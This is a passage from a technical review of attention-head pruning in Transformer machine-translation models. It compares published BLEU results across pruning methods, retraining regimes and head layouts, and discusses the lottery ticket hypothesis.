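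The subtitle scores hardly depend on the number of heads. The model with 28 heads scored slightly higher than the one with 104, and all three pruned models are within 0.04 points of each other. The loss of about 0.15 points already appears after the lightest pruning, so it may come more from chance variation in further training than from missing heads. Rounding could also explain some of it, because Voita and colleagues give the full models' scores to only one decimal place. They report no significance tests or repeated runs.

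Extra training might also have raised the pruned models' scores, since they trained for longer than the full models they are compared with. The table has no score for a full model given the same extra training. The benefit is probably small because the full models had already converged, but the extra training can be substantial. Hsu and colleagues trained their models for 50,000 updates, then pruned them over another 100,000 to 150,000.

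The best-known result from this work, the removal of 38 of 48 heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU points, covers encoder self-attention only. Removing the same share (79%) of all heads from the WMT model would leave 30 and, judging by the models with 36 and 26 heads, lower BLEU by about 0.6 points. The subtitle model lost only 0.13 points with 81% of all its heads removed.

### Why the subtitle model can lose more

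The most obvious difference is sentence length, which averages 24 tokens in the WMT data and 8 in the subtitles. Encoder self-attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so the average WMT sentence has 576 weights per head and the average subtitle has 64. Longer sentences also tend to have more clauses, more modifiers and more words between a verb and its subject. Since each head forms only one weighted average per token, a model can use more heads when it has to represent more relations at once.

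Simple heads can also carry information across a good part of a short sentence. A head that always attends to the previous token moves information one position, so four such heads in successive layers can move it four positions. That is half the length of an average subtitle but only a sixth of an average WMT sentence.

The subtitle model has to handle a wider range of verb agreement than the WMT model, although Voita and colleagues call WMT the more complex task. About 53% of subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT, and Russian verbs take different endings for "I", "you" and "she".

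The subtitle model also had more than twice as many sentence pairs, but at these average lengths they come to about 48 million tokens, against 60 million for WMT. A shortage of text therefore can't easily explain why the WMT model needs more heads. The datasets differ in both subject matter and sentence length, and the published scores cover whole test sets, so they can't separate the two effects. Scoring the pruned WMT model separately on short and long sentences would be a simple test of whether length matters.

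### Better choices or retraining?

Unlike Michel and colleagues' method, learned gates let the other weights adapt to the pruning. They also choose heads differently. Michel and colleagues' gradient score rates each head while all the others are fully on, whereas random gates switch many heads off at once. Training therefore includes cases where two heads with the same job are both missing, and the gates can learn to keep one of them.

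Choosing which heads to remove carefully can preserve a language model's performance even without retraining its weights. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) kept the weights of GPT-2 XL fixed and learned an on–off gate for each of its 1,200 heads. The gates removed 729 heads, or 61%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random raised it to 146.82. They trained the gates on other text from the same collection, so part of the improvement may come from tailoring the model to that material.

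Removing the heads took away most of the model's ability to recite passages it had memorised. Given the first 16 tokens of each passage, the full model could continue 5,590 of them word for word, and the pruned model only 315. A test score can hold steady while a model loses an ability that the test doesn't measure, and the same could happen with BLEU. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) also uses learned gates to study what heads do, sorting those of Llama 3 language models into ones that help with a task, ones that interfere and ones that make no difference.

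Li and colleagues tested the effect of head selection separately from that of retraining, using a German–English translation model with 72 heads. When they used the gradient ranking to cut the model to 24 heads without retraining, its output was meaningless and scored about 0 BLEU. Choosing the heads with learned gates, while still keeping all other weights fixed, kept the score above 20. The methods that trained the weights and gates together, including Voita and colleagues' method, scored even higher at almost every level of sparsity.

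## Do later pruning experiments agree on the number?

Most later experiments agree with Voita and colleagues that a translation model can lose about 60% of its heads while dropping only a few tenths of a BLEU point, provided its other weights keep training. The main exception is a 2020 experiment in which Behnke and Heafield ran Voita and colleagues' code on an English–German model. The model lost 2.0 BLEU points with 53% of its heads removed and 4.3 points with 67% removed.

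They trained a base Transformer with 144 heads on 4.56 million sentence pairs from the 2017 WMT competition. They then put a gate on every head and continued training at three values of $\lambda$, the penalty for keeping a head open.

| $\lambda$ | Share of heads removed | 2014 test set | 2015 test set | 2016 test set | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0% | 26.7 | 29.8 | 34.5 | 30.3 | |
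| 0.05 | 22% | 26.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 30.0 | −0.3 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 25.1 | 27.9 | 31.8 | 28.3 | −2.0 |
| 0.15 | 67% | 23.5 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 26.0 | −4.3 |

BLEU fell on all three test sets in the rerun, so an unlucky choice of test sentences can't explain the result. The English–Russian news model of Voita and colleagues lost only 0.24 points with 60% of its heads removed. The rerun lost fewer points than Michel and colleagues' model, which was pruned without retraining and lost about 10 points with 60% of its heads removed. Retraining therefore seems to have repaired some of the damage in the rerun, but much less than in Voita and colleagues' experiment.

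### Possible reasons for the failed rerun

The most visible difference is the target language, German instead of Russian. However, three other teams pruned English–German models and lost very little.

*Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) used a gate with no randomness. Each gate has an adjustable number $w$ and is 1 if $w$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This step is flat on both sides, which gives no slope to train on, so Kim and colleagues add a sawtooth wave to it. The wave never rises above 0.00001, so it barely changes the gate's value, but between drops it climbs with a slope of 1, which can be used for training. A penalty on the squared distance from a target share of heads lets the user choose the sparsity in advance.

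They trained a base Transformer from scratch for 472,000 updates on data from the 2014 WMT competition. On the 2014 test set, the model scored 27.32 BLEU with all 144 heads, 27.26 with 119, and 27.14 with 56. It therefore lost 0.18 points with 61% of its heads removed, while Behnke and Heafield's model lost 1.6 points on the same test set with only 53% removed.

Hsu and colleagues used the same random gates as Voita and colleagues, but in the fairseq toolkit instead of the original code. One of their models had a deep encoder and a single decoder layer. Pruning cut it from 112 heads to 37 and lowered BLEU by 0.2 points. A second model used a small recurrent unit in place of decoder self-attention and had no feed-forward network in the decoder. Pruning cut it from 104 heads to 26 and lowered BLEU from 28.9 to 28.6.

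All but one of the heads removed in these cuts of 67% and 75% came from the encoder, so the decoder lost a smaller share of its heads. The models also learned from translations produced by a group of larger models. Such translations are more predictable than human ones, so a small model can imitate them more easily.

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, the third team (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2020) removed heads at random from base Transformers and then retrained the models for 30 epochs. They trained one model on English–Russian and another on English–German, each with 2.5 million sentence pairs, the same number that Voita and colleagues took from WMT.

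The full models scored 29.09 BLEU on English–Russian and 27.95 on English–German. Pruning changed those scores as follows:

| Share of 144 heads removed | Change, English–Russian | Change, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.50 | +0.24 |
| 50% | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| 60% | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| 75% | −0.87 | −0.46 |
| 81% | −1.12 | −1.15 |
| 87% | −1.62 | −1.03 |

Each figure uses the average score from three random choices of heads, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. In the last row, every attention sub-layer has one head left. Pruning lowers English–German scores about as much as English–Russian scores, which is strong evidence that the language pair did not cause the rerun's losses.

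The gains at 25% may come from the 30 extra epochs, which the full models apparently did not get. If so, the lightly pruned models are a fairer baseline, and removing 60% of the heads lowers BLEU by 0.65 points on English–Russian and 0.31 on English–German. Comparing against a model that stopped training earlier can mask a loss of several tenths of a point, but not the 2 to 4 points lost in the rerun.

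The amount of training data is also an unlikely cause. Behnke and Heafield used more sentence pairs than Voita and colleagues, but Hsu and colleagues used 4 million, about as many as Behnke and Heafield, and lost little BLEU.

Too little retraining is also an unlikely explanation, because Behnke and Heafield continued training for as long as they had trained the full model. They also changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and how it falls over time, but neither change helped.

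The choice of $\lambda$ is harder to judge, because suitable values can differ between data sets. But the three values in the rerun cover sparsities from 22% to 67%, and the losses grow steadily across that range, so a fourth value would probably have followed the same trend. A strong penalty could still hurt the model by closing the wrong gates, or by closing gates faster than the other weights can adapt.

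A poor choice of heads would have to be much worse than a random one, since Budhraja and colleagues lost only 0.07 BLEU points on English–German after removing 60% of the heads at random. This is possible because their random cuts were spread over all the layers, while learned gates can remove every head from some sub-layers. Behnke and Heafield do not report which heads survived in the rerun.

The fault may therefore lie in how the surviving weights adapted. One possible cause is batch size, the amount of text used for each update. Voita and colleagues used about 16,000 source tokens per batch and stress that a Transformer's quality depends heavily on batch size. Their example settings put 4,000 tokens on each graphics processor, so a user with a single processor must also configure the program to combine several small batches into one update. Behnke and Heafield don't give the batch size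 of their rerun. Their full model reached a normal score, which counts against this explanation, but random gates add noise to training and might make it more sensitive to small batches. None of these papers tests this, and the cause of the failure remains unknown.

### Five methods on one model

In 2021, Li and colleagues tested five pruning methods on the same German–English model, so their results can show how much depends on the method, which experiments on different models can't. They trained the model on the IWSLT 2014 data and report that it has 72 heads in total and six per layer. These figures are inconsistent, because six heads in each of the model's 18 attention sub-layers would make 108. The percentages in the paper match a total of 72, which implies four heads per sub-layer.

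Two of the methods leave the trained weights unchanged. One is Michel and colleagues' gradient ranking, and the other learns an importance weight for each head during one extra epoch. The other three prune the model while training it. They are Voita and colleagues' random gates, Li and colleagues' own differentiable subset pruning, and a simplified version of Li and colleagues' method. These three had the same 60 epochs of training as the full model, so extra training can't have raised their scores.

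### How differentiable subset pruning works

Differentiable subset pruning has no $\lambda$. The user fixes the number of heads to keep, $K$, and the heads compete for the $K$ places.

Each head $h$ has a weight $w_h$, which training can raise or lower, and its importance is $e^{w_h}$. At every training step, the program adds random noise to each weight:

$$r_h=w_h+n_h,\qquad n_h=-\log(-\log u_h)$$

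Here $u_h$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Noise of this form is called Gumbel noise, and it makes the probability that head $h$ gets the highest score $r_h$ proportional to the head's importance. A head with a weight of 1 is therefore $e\approx2.7$ times as likely to come first as a head with a weight of 0. Keeping the $K$ highest scores is equivalent to drawing $K$ heads one at a time without replacement. Because of the noise, training sometimes tries heads with low weights, which may turn out to be useful.

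The difficulty is that "keep the top $K$" is an all-or-nothing choice. A small change in a weight usually leaves the selected set unchanged, so there is no slope to tell training which weights to raise. Li and colleagues replace the choice with a gradual one, built from $K$ rounds of softmax:

$$g_h^{(k)}=\frac{\exp(r_h^{(k)}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j^{(k)}/\tau)},\qquad r_h^{(k+1)}=r_h^{(k)}+\log\left(1-g_h^{(k)}\right),\qquad g_h=\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_h^{(k)}$$

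The first round uses the noisy scores to divide one place among all the heads, with most of it going to the head with the highest score. The second formula then lowers each head's score according to the share it received. If a head received nearly the whole place, its score falls sharply, so most of the next place goes to the other heads. The gate $g_h$ is the total that head $h$ receives over all the rounds, and the gates always add up to $K$.

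The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly each round divides its place. Suppose there are three heads and two places:

| Head | Weight $w_h$ | Noise $n_h$ | Score $r_h$ | Gate at $\tau=1$ | Gate at $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

At a temperature of 1, head C still passes on 42% of its output even though it ranks last. At 0.1, the gates come close to selecting only A and B. For the translation model, Li and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.00000001 over the first 15,000 training steps and then held it there.

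Lowering the temperature also helps stabilize the selection of heads. When Li and colleagues pruned BERT to 12 heads this way, the selected set stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the rest of the training adapted the model to those heads. When the temperature was not lowered, the set kept changing throughout training.

The simplified version, called the straight-through estimator, makes the exact top-$K$ choice at every step but computes slopes as if that choice had passed the scores through unchanged. This makes the slopes wrong, but the method has fewer settings to tune.

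The same weights $w_h$ can also be learned with the rest of the model frozen. This gives the learned ranking without retraining.

### What the comparison found

The full model scored 34.55 BLEU. These are the scores after pruning:

| Heads kept, of 72 | Share removed | Gradient ranking, no retraining | Learned ranking, no retraining | Random gates, joint training | Straight-through, joint training | Subset pruning, joint training |
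|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17% | 11.18 | 32.21 | 34.14 | 34.56 | 34.83 |
| 48 | 33% | 2.64 | 31.58 | 34.20 | 34.02 | 34.82 |
| 36 | 50% | 1.20 | 25.84 | 33.82 | 33.22 | 34.58 |
| 24 | 67% | 0.13 | 20.40 | 33.44 | 33.71 | 33.72 |
| 12 | 83% | 0.05 | 3.80 | 32.33 | 30.71 | 32.74 |
| 8 | 89% | 0.04 | 0.63 | 31.26 | 28.77 | 32.68 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 29.09 | 25.45 | 30.33 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 20.38 | 20.37 | 20.64 |

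With subset pruning and joint training, removing half the model's heads did not lower BLEU. Removing two thirds lowered it by 0.83 points, and removing all but four lowered it by 4.22. That last drop is far larger than the few tenths that other pruning researchers accept, though Li and colleagues describe it as "without causing much degradation". Surprisingly, a model with so few heads can still translate, and even one with a single head scores about 20 BLEU. That head presumably belongs to decoder-encoder attention, the decoder's only link to the source sentence.

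The scores are quite noisy. The straight-through method scored 32.01 with 28 heads and 33.71 with 24, although a model with fewer heads should do no better. Differences of a few tenths between the three joint methods therefore mean little. With 12, 8 or 4 heads, random gates and subset pruning both score well above the straight-through method, but with a single head all three score about the same.

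With random gates, BLEU fell 0.45 points after only four of the 72 heads were removed, and just 0.28 more with 36 heads left. The early loss probably comes from training with the gates rather than from removing heads. Li and colleagues pruned from the start of training, which had lowered BLEU by a few tenths of a point in preliminary tests by Voita and colleagues. Li and colleagues also had to open or close a few gates by hand to reach each head count, because $\lambda$ alone did not produce it.

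Michel and colleagues' result with the gradient ranking also failed to replicate. Their German–English model, trained on the same IWSLT data, kept 85–90% of its BLEU score with 40% of its heads removed. When Li and colleagues removed 39% of the heads, their model scored 2.30 BLEU, or 7% of its original score.

Their model could evidently do without that many heads, and the gradient ranking picked the wrong ones. When the learned ranking was used to remove the same number of heads from the same trained model, the model kept 28.70 BLEU, or 83% of the original. Their model had half as many heads, so each one may also have mattered more.

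Li and colleagues' formula for the gradient score may explain why. It omits Michel and colleagues' rescaling within each layer, and without that rescaling, pruning by rank can remove most of a layer with small gradients at once. Repeating the comparison with rescaled scores would show whether this is the cause.

### Experiments since 2021

Later translation experiments tend to change the model's training as well as its number of heads. In *Finding the Pillars of Strength for Multi-Head Attention*, Ni, Mao and colleagues (2023) first train the heads to become redundant. In each attention sub-layer, a clustering program sorts the eight heads into two groups by their attention weights, values and outputs. An extra term in the loss then makes the heads within each group more alike and the two groups more different.

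Once the groups are stable, the weights stay fixed for one pass through the training data. For each batch, the head that best represents its group gets a vote. The method keeps the head with the most votes in each group, removes the others, and trains the model further so that it adapts. Keeping two heads in each sub-layer leaves 36 of the model's 144 heads and reduces its parameters from 44 million to 30 million.

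Ni and colleagues report that removing the other heads did not reduce quality. On all their translation data sets, the pruned model also scored higher than two ordinary Transformers of the same size, one with fewer layers and one with shorter vectors. The result at 75% is better than random pruning achieved, and it shows that training can prepare a model to lose three quarters of its heads. The earlier experiments tested something slightly different because they started from models without this preparation.

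Behnke and Heafield (2021), in *Pruning Neural Machine Translation for Speed Using Group Lasso*, removed whole rows, columns and blocks of weights from both the feed-forward networks and attention during training. In that year's WMT efficiency competition, their models ran 1.9 to 2.7 times faster than unoptimised ones and lost 0.9 to 1.7 BLEU points. The models also stored their weights at lower precision, so these results do not isolate the effect of removing heads.

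*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) compares differentiable subset pruning with a new method on two text-classification tasks, but not on translation. It reports that subset pruning tends to keep heads close to the model's output. Li and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in BERT, where the layers closest to the output lost their heads first. Both studies used the same sentence-comparison task, MNLI, so which heads subset pruning keeps may depend on the model or the training settings.

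### Where the disagreement comes from

The disagreement is easiest to see at one level of pruning. The experiments below all removed roughly 60% to 67% of the heads.

| Experiment | Language pair | Share of all heads removed | Other weights trained? | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | English–French | 60% of 288 | No | about −10 |
| Li and colleagues, gradient ranking | German–English | 67% of 72 | No | −34.4 |
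| Li and colleagues, learned ranking | German–English | 67% of 72 | No | −14.2 |
| Li and colleagues, subset pruning | German–English | 67% of 72 | Yes | −0.8 |
| Voita and colleagues, news | English–Russian | 60% of 144 | Yes | −0.24 |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | English–Russian | 58% of 144 | Yes | −0.17 |
| Kim and colleagues | English–German | 61% of 144 | Yes | −0.18 |
| Budhraja and colleagues, random heads | English–German | 60% of 144 | Yes | −0.07 |
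| Hsu and colleagues | English–German | 67% of 112 | Yes | −0.2 |
| Behnke and Heafield, rerun | English–German | 67% of 144 | Yes | −4.3 |

Retraining makes the largest difference. Li and colleagues measured this most cleanly, because they learned the importance of heads in the same way with and without training the other weights. Training those weights raised BLEU by 3 points with a third of the heads removed, 13 with two thirds removed and 29 with five sixths removed. The two versions may have kept different heads, so some of this gain may not come from the weights adapting.

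The choice of heads matters a great deal without retraining. With 24 of the 72 heads left, the learned ranking scored 20 BLEU points higher than the gradient ranking. The choice matters much less with retraining. On English–Russian, removing 75% of the heads lowered BLEU by 0.87 points when Budhraja and colleagues chose heads at random, and by 0.54 when Voita and colleagues used learned gates. At about 81%, the losses were 1.12 and 0.70. If the two teams' models are comparable, careful selection therefore reduced the loss by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The choice matters more again when almost no heads are left. With four heads, the scores of the three joint methods in Li and colleagues' comparison spanned nearly 5 points.

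Data and language pair changed the BLEU loss by less than a point. When Voita and colleagues pruned about 81% of the heads, the losses for their news and subtitle models differed by 0.6 points. In Budhraja and colleagues' experiments, the losses for the two language pairs never differed by more than about 0.6 points at the same sparsity.

The effect of the model is the least certain. The models in the table have between 72 and 288 heads, but none of these teams varied the number of heads in the full model while keeping the data and pruning method the same. The percentage of heads a model can lose can also depend on where those heads are. Hsu and colleagues' deep encoder held 96 of the model's 112 heads, and pruning with learned gates removes encoder heads most readily, so a 67% cut was easier for that model than for one with a full-sized decoder.

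## Would a model trained with few heads do as well?

A translation model trained with few heads from the start does nearly as well as a larger model pruned to the same number. When the two had the same heads in the same layers, the model trained from scratch usually scored 0.2 to 0.5 BLEU points lower. Behnke and Heafield avoided this shortfall by starting with a full set of heads and pruning it early in training.

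### Fewer heads in every layer

The simplest test is to train models with different numbers of heads. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) did this with English–German base models, keeping the total size of each attention sub-layer fixed, so that models with fewer heads had larger ones. With eight heads, each head's keys had 64 numbers; with one head, they had 512. One head per sub-layer gave 24.9 BLEU on the development set, 0.9 points less than eight heads. Sixteen heads did no better than eight, and 32 did worse, perhaps because their keys had only 16 numbers. Shortening the eight-head model's keys to 16 numbers also lowered its score, from 25.8 to 25.1.

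That test removed no weights, whereas pruning deletes whole heads and leaves the others at their old size. Behnke and Heafield therefore kept every head at 64 numbers when they trained versions of Transformer-big with 16, 8, 4 and 2 heads per sub-layer on English–German data. An attempt with 32 heads ran out of memory. Going from 16 heads per sub-layer to two cut the total by 88%, from 288 to 36, but lowered the average BLEU on three test sets by only 0.6 points, from 30.1 to 29.5. The model with eight heads per sub-layer scored highest, at 30.4, but its lead of 0.3 points over the model with 16 could be chance.

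*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) compares English–German models that all have 211 million parameters. The full model has eight heads per attention sub-layer, each with keys of 128 numbers. The other models divide a total key length of 128 per sub-layer among one, two, four or eight heads, and have wider feed-forward networks to make up for the weights removed from attention.

| Heads per sub-layer | Total size fixed (2017) | Head size fixed (Behnke and Heafield) | Total key length of 128 (Shazeer) |
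|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | | 25.8 |
| 2 | | 29.5 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 25.5 | 29.8 | 26.1 |
| 8 | 25.8 | 30.4 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 25.8 | 30.1 | |
| 32 | 25.4 | | |

Only scores within a column are comparable. Shazeer's full model scored 26.7, and the versions with smaller attention layers scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower with the same total number of weights. About 66 million weights were therefore more useful in attention than in the feed-forward networks. Eight very small heads did no better than one large one, so the number of heads alone does not determine the score.

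*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) reports that German–English models with one head per encoder layer (six encoder heads instead of 48) and the usual number in the decoder scored slightly but consistently lower than standard models in both directions.

### The pruned layout, trained from scratch

All these models have the same number of heads in every layer, while pruning can leave five heads in one layer and none in the next. For a fair comparison, Voita and colleagues trained new models from random weights, using the same head layouts that remained after pruning with their gates. The full models scored 29.6 BLEU on the WMT news data and 32.4 on subtitles.

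| Training data | Heads kept, of 144 | Pruned model | Same layout from scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 | −0.15 |
| WMT | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 | −0.41 |
| WMT | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 | −0.50 |
| WMT | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 | −0.49 |
| Subtitles | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 | −0.01 |
| Subtitles | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 | −0.25 |
| Subtitles | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 | −0.43 |

The model trained from scratch scored lower than the pruned model in all seven comparisons. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but if the two methods were equally good, seven lower scores out of seven would occur only about once in 128 times. The gap is negligible after light pruning and reaches almost half a BLEU point when three quarters or more of the heads are removed.

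The models trained from scratch still did well. With 26 heads, the news model lost only 1.2 BLEU points. These models had some help from the large one, because pruning it had already found a good number of heads for each layer. Anyone who started with a small model would have to guess those numbers.

Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has few of them from the start. They note that research on model compression had found the same pattern in other networks. The pruned models may also have done better because they trained for longer, first as full models and then again with gates.

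### The lottery ticket hypothesis

The shortfall fits the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin put forward in 2019. Under this hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights contains a smaller network that, trained alone from those same weights, could match the large network's accuracy in no more training steps. This smaller network, called a "winning ticket", owes its success partly to its starting weights, so it should do worse if they are randomly chosen again.

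Suppose one in five random draws gives a head starting weights that let it learn to link verbs to their subjects. A layer with eight heads then has an 83% chance of containing at least one such head, compared with 36% for a layer with two heads. If pruning removes six of the eight heads but keeps one that learned this link, the remaining two-head layer is better than most two-head layers trained from scratch.

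Most research on the lottery ticket hypothesis prunes single weights. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) does this in translation models. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) does it for attention in general and removes no heads. Behnke and Heafield applied the hypothesis to whole heads.

### Pruning in the early stages of training

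A direct test of the hypothesis would train the full model to the end, choose the heads, and then train the smaller model from the original starting weights. This takes two full training runs, or many more if the heads go a few at a time. Behnke and Heafield used a cheaper loop:

1. Train the full model briefly and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of all its weights.
2. Train it a little further.
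3. Remove the heads with the lowest confidence.
4. Reset the remaining weights to the checkpoint and go back to step 2.
5. When enough heads are gone, train the model to the end.

A head's confidence is its largest attention weight for each token, averaged over the tokens of a development set. If a head's largest weights for three tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its confidence is 0.8. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has a confidence of 0.1. Voita and colleagues had found that confident heads tend to be important, with an exception.

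Behnke and Heafield remove a few heads per round because the remaining heads may take over the roles of the removed ones, changing which heads the model can spare. Two of their entries in a 2020 competition give some support for this. Both had only six encoder heads left, but the one pruned by three heads per round scored 40.8 BLEU, and the one pruned by six per round scored 40.2.

Their first model translates Turkish into English. They trained it on about 200,000 human-translated sentence pairs and 800,000 pairs with machine-generated Turkish. They saved the checkpoint after 12,000 updates. Each round added 8,000 updates and removed eight heads.

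| Heads kept, of 144 | Share removed | Average BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0% | 22.6 | |
| 72 | 50% | 22.9 | +0.3 |
| 56 | 61% | 22.8 | +0.2 |
| 48 | 67% | 22.7 | +0.1 |
| 40 | 72% | 22.5 | −0.1 |
| 32 | 78% | 22.0 | −0.6 |
| 24 | 83% | 21.9 | −0.7 |

The model with 40 heads has 86% fewer than the usual Transformer-big, which has 288 heads, or 16 per sub-layer. But Behnke and Heafield did not train a Turkish–English model with 288 heads, so the loss in BLEU relative to one is unknown.

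They conclude that pruning early gives a better trade-off than pruning after training. Their evidence includes their own rerun of Voita and colleagues' method, which lost 4.3 BLEU points with 67% of heads pruned. Voita and colleagues originally reported losses of 0.13 to 0.70 points with 75% to 82% pruned, which is much closer to the loop's results. The loop may have a small advantage around 70%, but the languages and models differ too much to be sure.

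### Lucky weights or a good layout?

The second model gives a better test of the lottery ticket hypothesis. It is an English–German "student", a small model trained to imitate a larger one's translations. It has 48 encoder heads and uses a fast recurrent unit instead of decoder self-attention. The pruning loop removed only encoder heads, three per round. Behnke and Heafield then retrained each pruned layout from new random weights.

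| Encoder heads kept, of 48 | Share removed | Change, pruned early | Change, same layout from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 56% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 18 | 63% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 15 | 69% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 12 | 75% | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 81% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 88% | −0.9 | −1.1 |

Retraining from new random weights lowered BLEU at every pruning level. The gap peaks at 0.4 points with 75% of heads removed and shrinks to 0.2 with 88% removed, although Behnke and Heafield describe it as widening with sparsity. When only six encoder heads remain, most of the loss comes from having so few heads rather than from their starting weights.

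Longer training probably doesn't explain the gap here, though it could in Voita and colleagues' comparison. Each reset discards the updates made during that round, so the pruned student's final weights come from 25,000 updates before the checkpoint and about 400,000 after the last reset, fewer than the full student's 475,000.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the starting weights were lucky. The loop resets the heads to a checkpoint taken after 25,000 updates, when they had already trained alongside all the others. That early training in a full model might help any head, whatever its starting weights. Removing heads at random and resetting the rest to the same checkpoint would distinguish the two explanations, but Behnke and Heafield do not report such a test.

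The layout may also matter. Behnke and Heafield trained a student with four heads in every layer, including the decoder's attention to the source sentence. It scored 39.0 on the 2019 test set, compared with 39.9 for the full student. The layout with 12 encoder heads scored 39.4 when trained from scratch and 39.8 when pruned early. The reported percentages imply that this layout scored higher with fewer heads, 20 in total compared with the uniform student's 28. Unlike the uniform student, though, it kept all the decoder heads that attend to the source sentence, which may account for some of its lead.

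### Extra training, speed and size

The loop makes training longer. For the student with 81% of its encoder heads removed, the whole procedure took 620,000 updates, 31% more than ordinary training. Behnke and Heafield estimate that pruning adds about a day for a model that normally trains for two or three days.

In return, translation is faster. At 72% pruning, the Turkish–English model ran 1.5 times as fast, its BLEU fell from 21.9 to 21.6 on the test set used for timing, and its file shrank from 670 to 566 megabytes. The student sped up less, by about 10 to 15%, with 75% of its encoder heads removed. In the competition, a pruned student translated 2,282 words per second on one processor core, compared with 2,050 for the full version, and 9,518 instead of 8,210 on a graphics processor. It had 14.5 million weights instead of 15.7 million.

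The difference arises mainly in the decoder. The encoder processes a whole sentence at once, but the decoder runs again for each token it produces. Pruning removed many decoder heads from the Turkish–English model but none from the student's decoder, which was already fast.

Shazeer sped up the decoder much more without removing its heads. At each step, the decoder has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory, which can take longer than the calculations. In multi-query attention, the heads of a sub-layer keep their own queries but share a single set of keys and values. This cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds for a large translation batch, while BLEU on the development set fell from 26.7 to 26.5. The Llama 3 language models use a compromise in which groups of heads share keys and values, as Adler (2025) notes in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for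 Multi-Head Attention*.

### When heads become unequal

Early pruning can work only if useful heads can be distinguished from useless ones after a short period of training. Michel and colleagues pruned their small German–English model at different epochs during training. In the first two epochs, BLEU fell roughly in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth epoch on, the model had a group of unimportant heads whose removal reduced BLEU relatively little. Training ran for 40 epochs, so this difference between heads emerged within the first quarter of training.

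Michel and colleagues infer that all heads matter about equally at first. The straight line could also mean that their gradient ranking doesn't yet show which heads are useful. Either way, the result is a reason not to prune immediately. It fits the timing of Behnke and Heafield's loop, which removed the student's first heads after 40,000 updates, about a twelfth of ordinary training.

A mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) has two similar phases. The model is a single attention layer that has to pick out one relevant token among others that contain only noise. The relevant token's signal has several components. For example, one might be the same in every sequence, while another flips between positive and negative.

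All the heads first learn the average signal, which includes the constant component but not the flipping one. Identical heads receive the same updates, so heads can separate only if small random differences between them grow. In a simulation, two heads began to learn the constant component after about 1 unit of training time and separated after about 10. The random differences may come from the starting weights, as the lottery ticket hypothesis would suggest, or from the order of the training examples.

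In this model, surplus heads can do harm. Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head with no useful role still contributes to the layer's output, which adds noise. This might explain why the Turkish–English model improved slightly when it lost half its heads, although nobody has tested this explanation.

Extra heads can also end up doing almost nothing. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), small attention models learned to fit linear relationships from examples. Models with several heads did better than models with one, but the multi-head models behaved nearly identically however many heads they had. Some heads became "dummy" heads with weights close to zero.

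### Do extra heads mainly make training easier?

A pruned model shows how well a small set of heads can perform with good weights. If a model with the same layout scores lower when trained from scratch, the gap between the two comes from the difficulty of training a small model, because the same heads could have done better. The remaining gap, between the pruned model and the full model, may come from a real shortage of heads.

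| Model | Heads removed | Total loss from scratch | Part that pruning avoids | Part that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues, news | 75% of all | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Voita and colleagues, news | 82% of all | 1.19 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | 81% of all | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Behnke and Heafield, student | 75% of encoder | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Behnke and Heafield, student | 88% of encoder | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

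Training difficulty accounts for about three quarters of the BLEU loss on subtitles, half or a little less on news, and a fifth for the student with six encoder heads. Longer training may have inflated this share for Voita and colleagues' models, but the share could also be larger if a better pruning method found better weights for the same heads.

Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, argue that the main benefit of multiple heads is stable training. They rearranged the English–German base model so that its heads work one after another instead of in parallel. The result has 48 encoder layers and 48 decoder layers, with one head per attention sub-layer and feed-forward networks an eighth of the usual width. It scored 28.40 BLEU, compared with 27.90 for the standard model, with almost the same number of weights. Liu and colleagues explain that a head can build on the results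 of heads in earlier layers but can't use those of other heads in its own layer.

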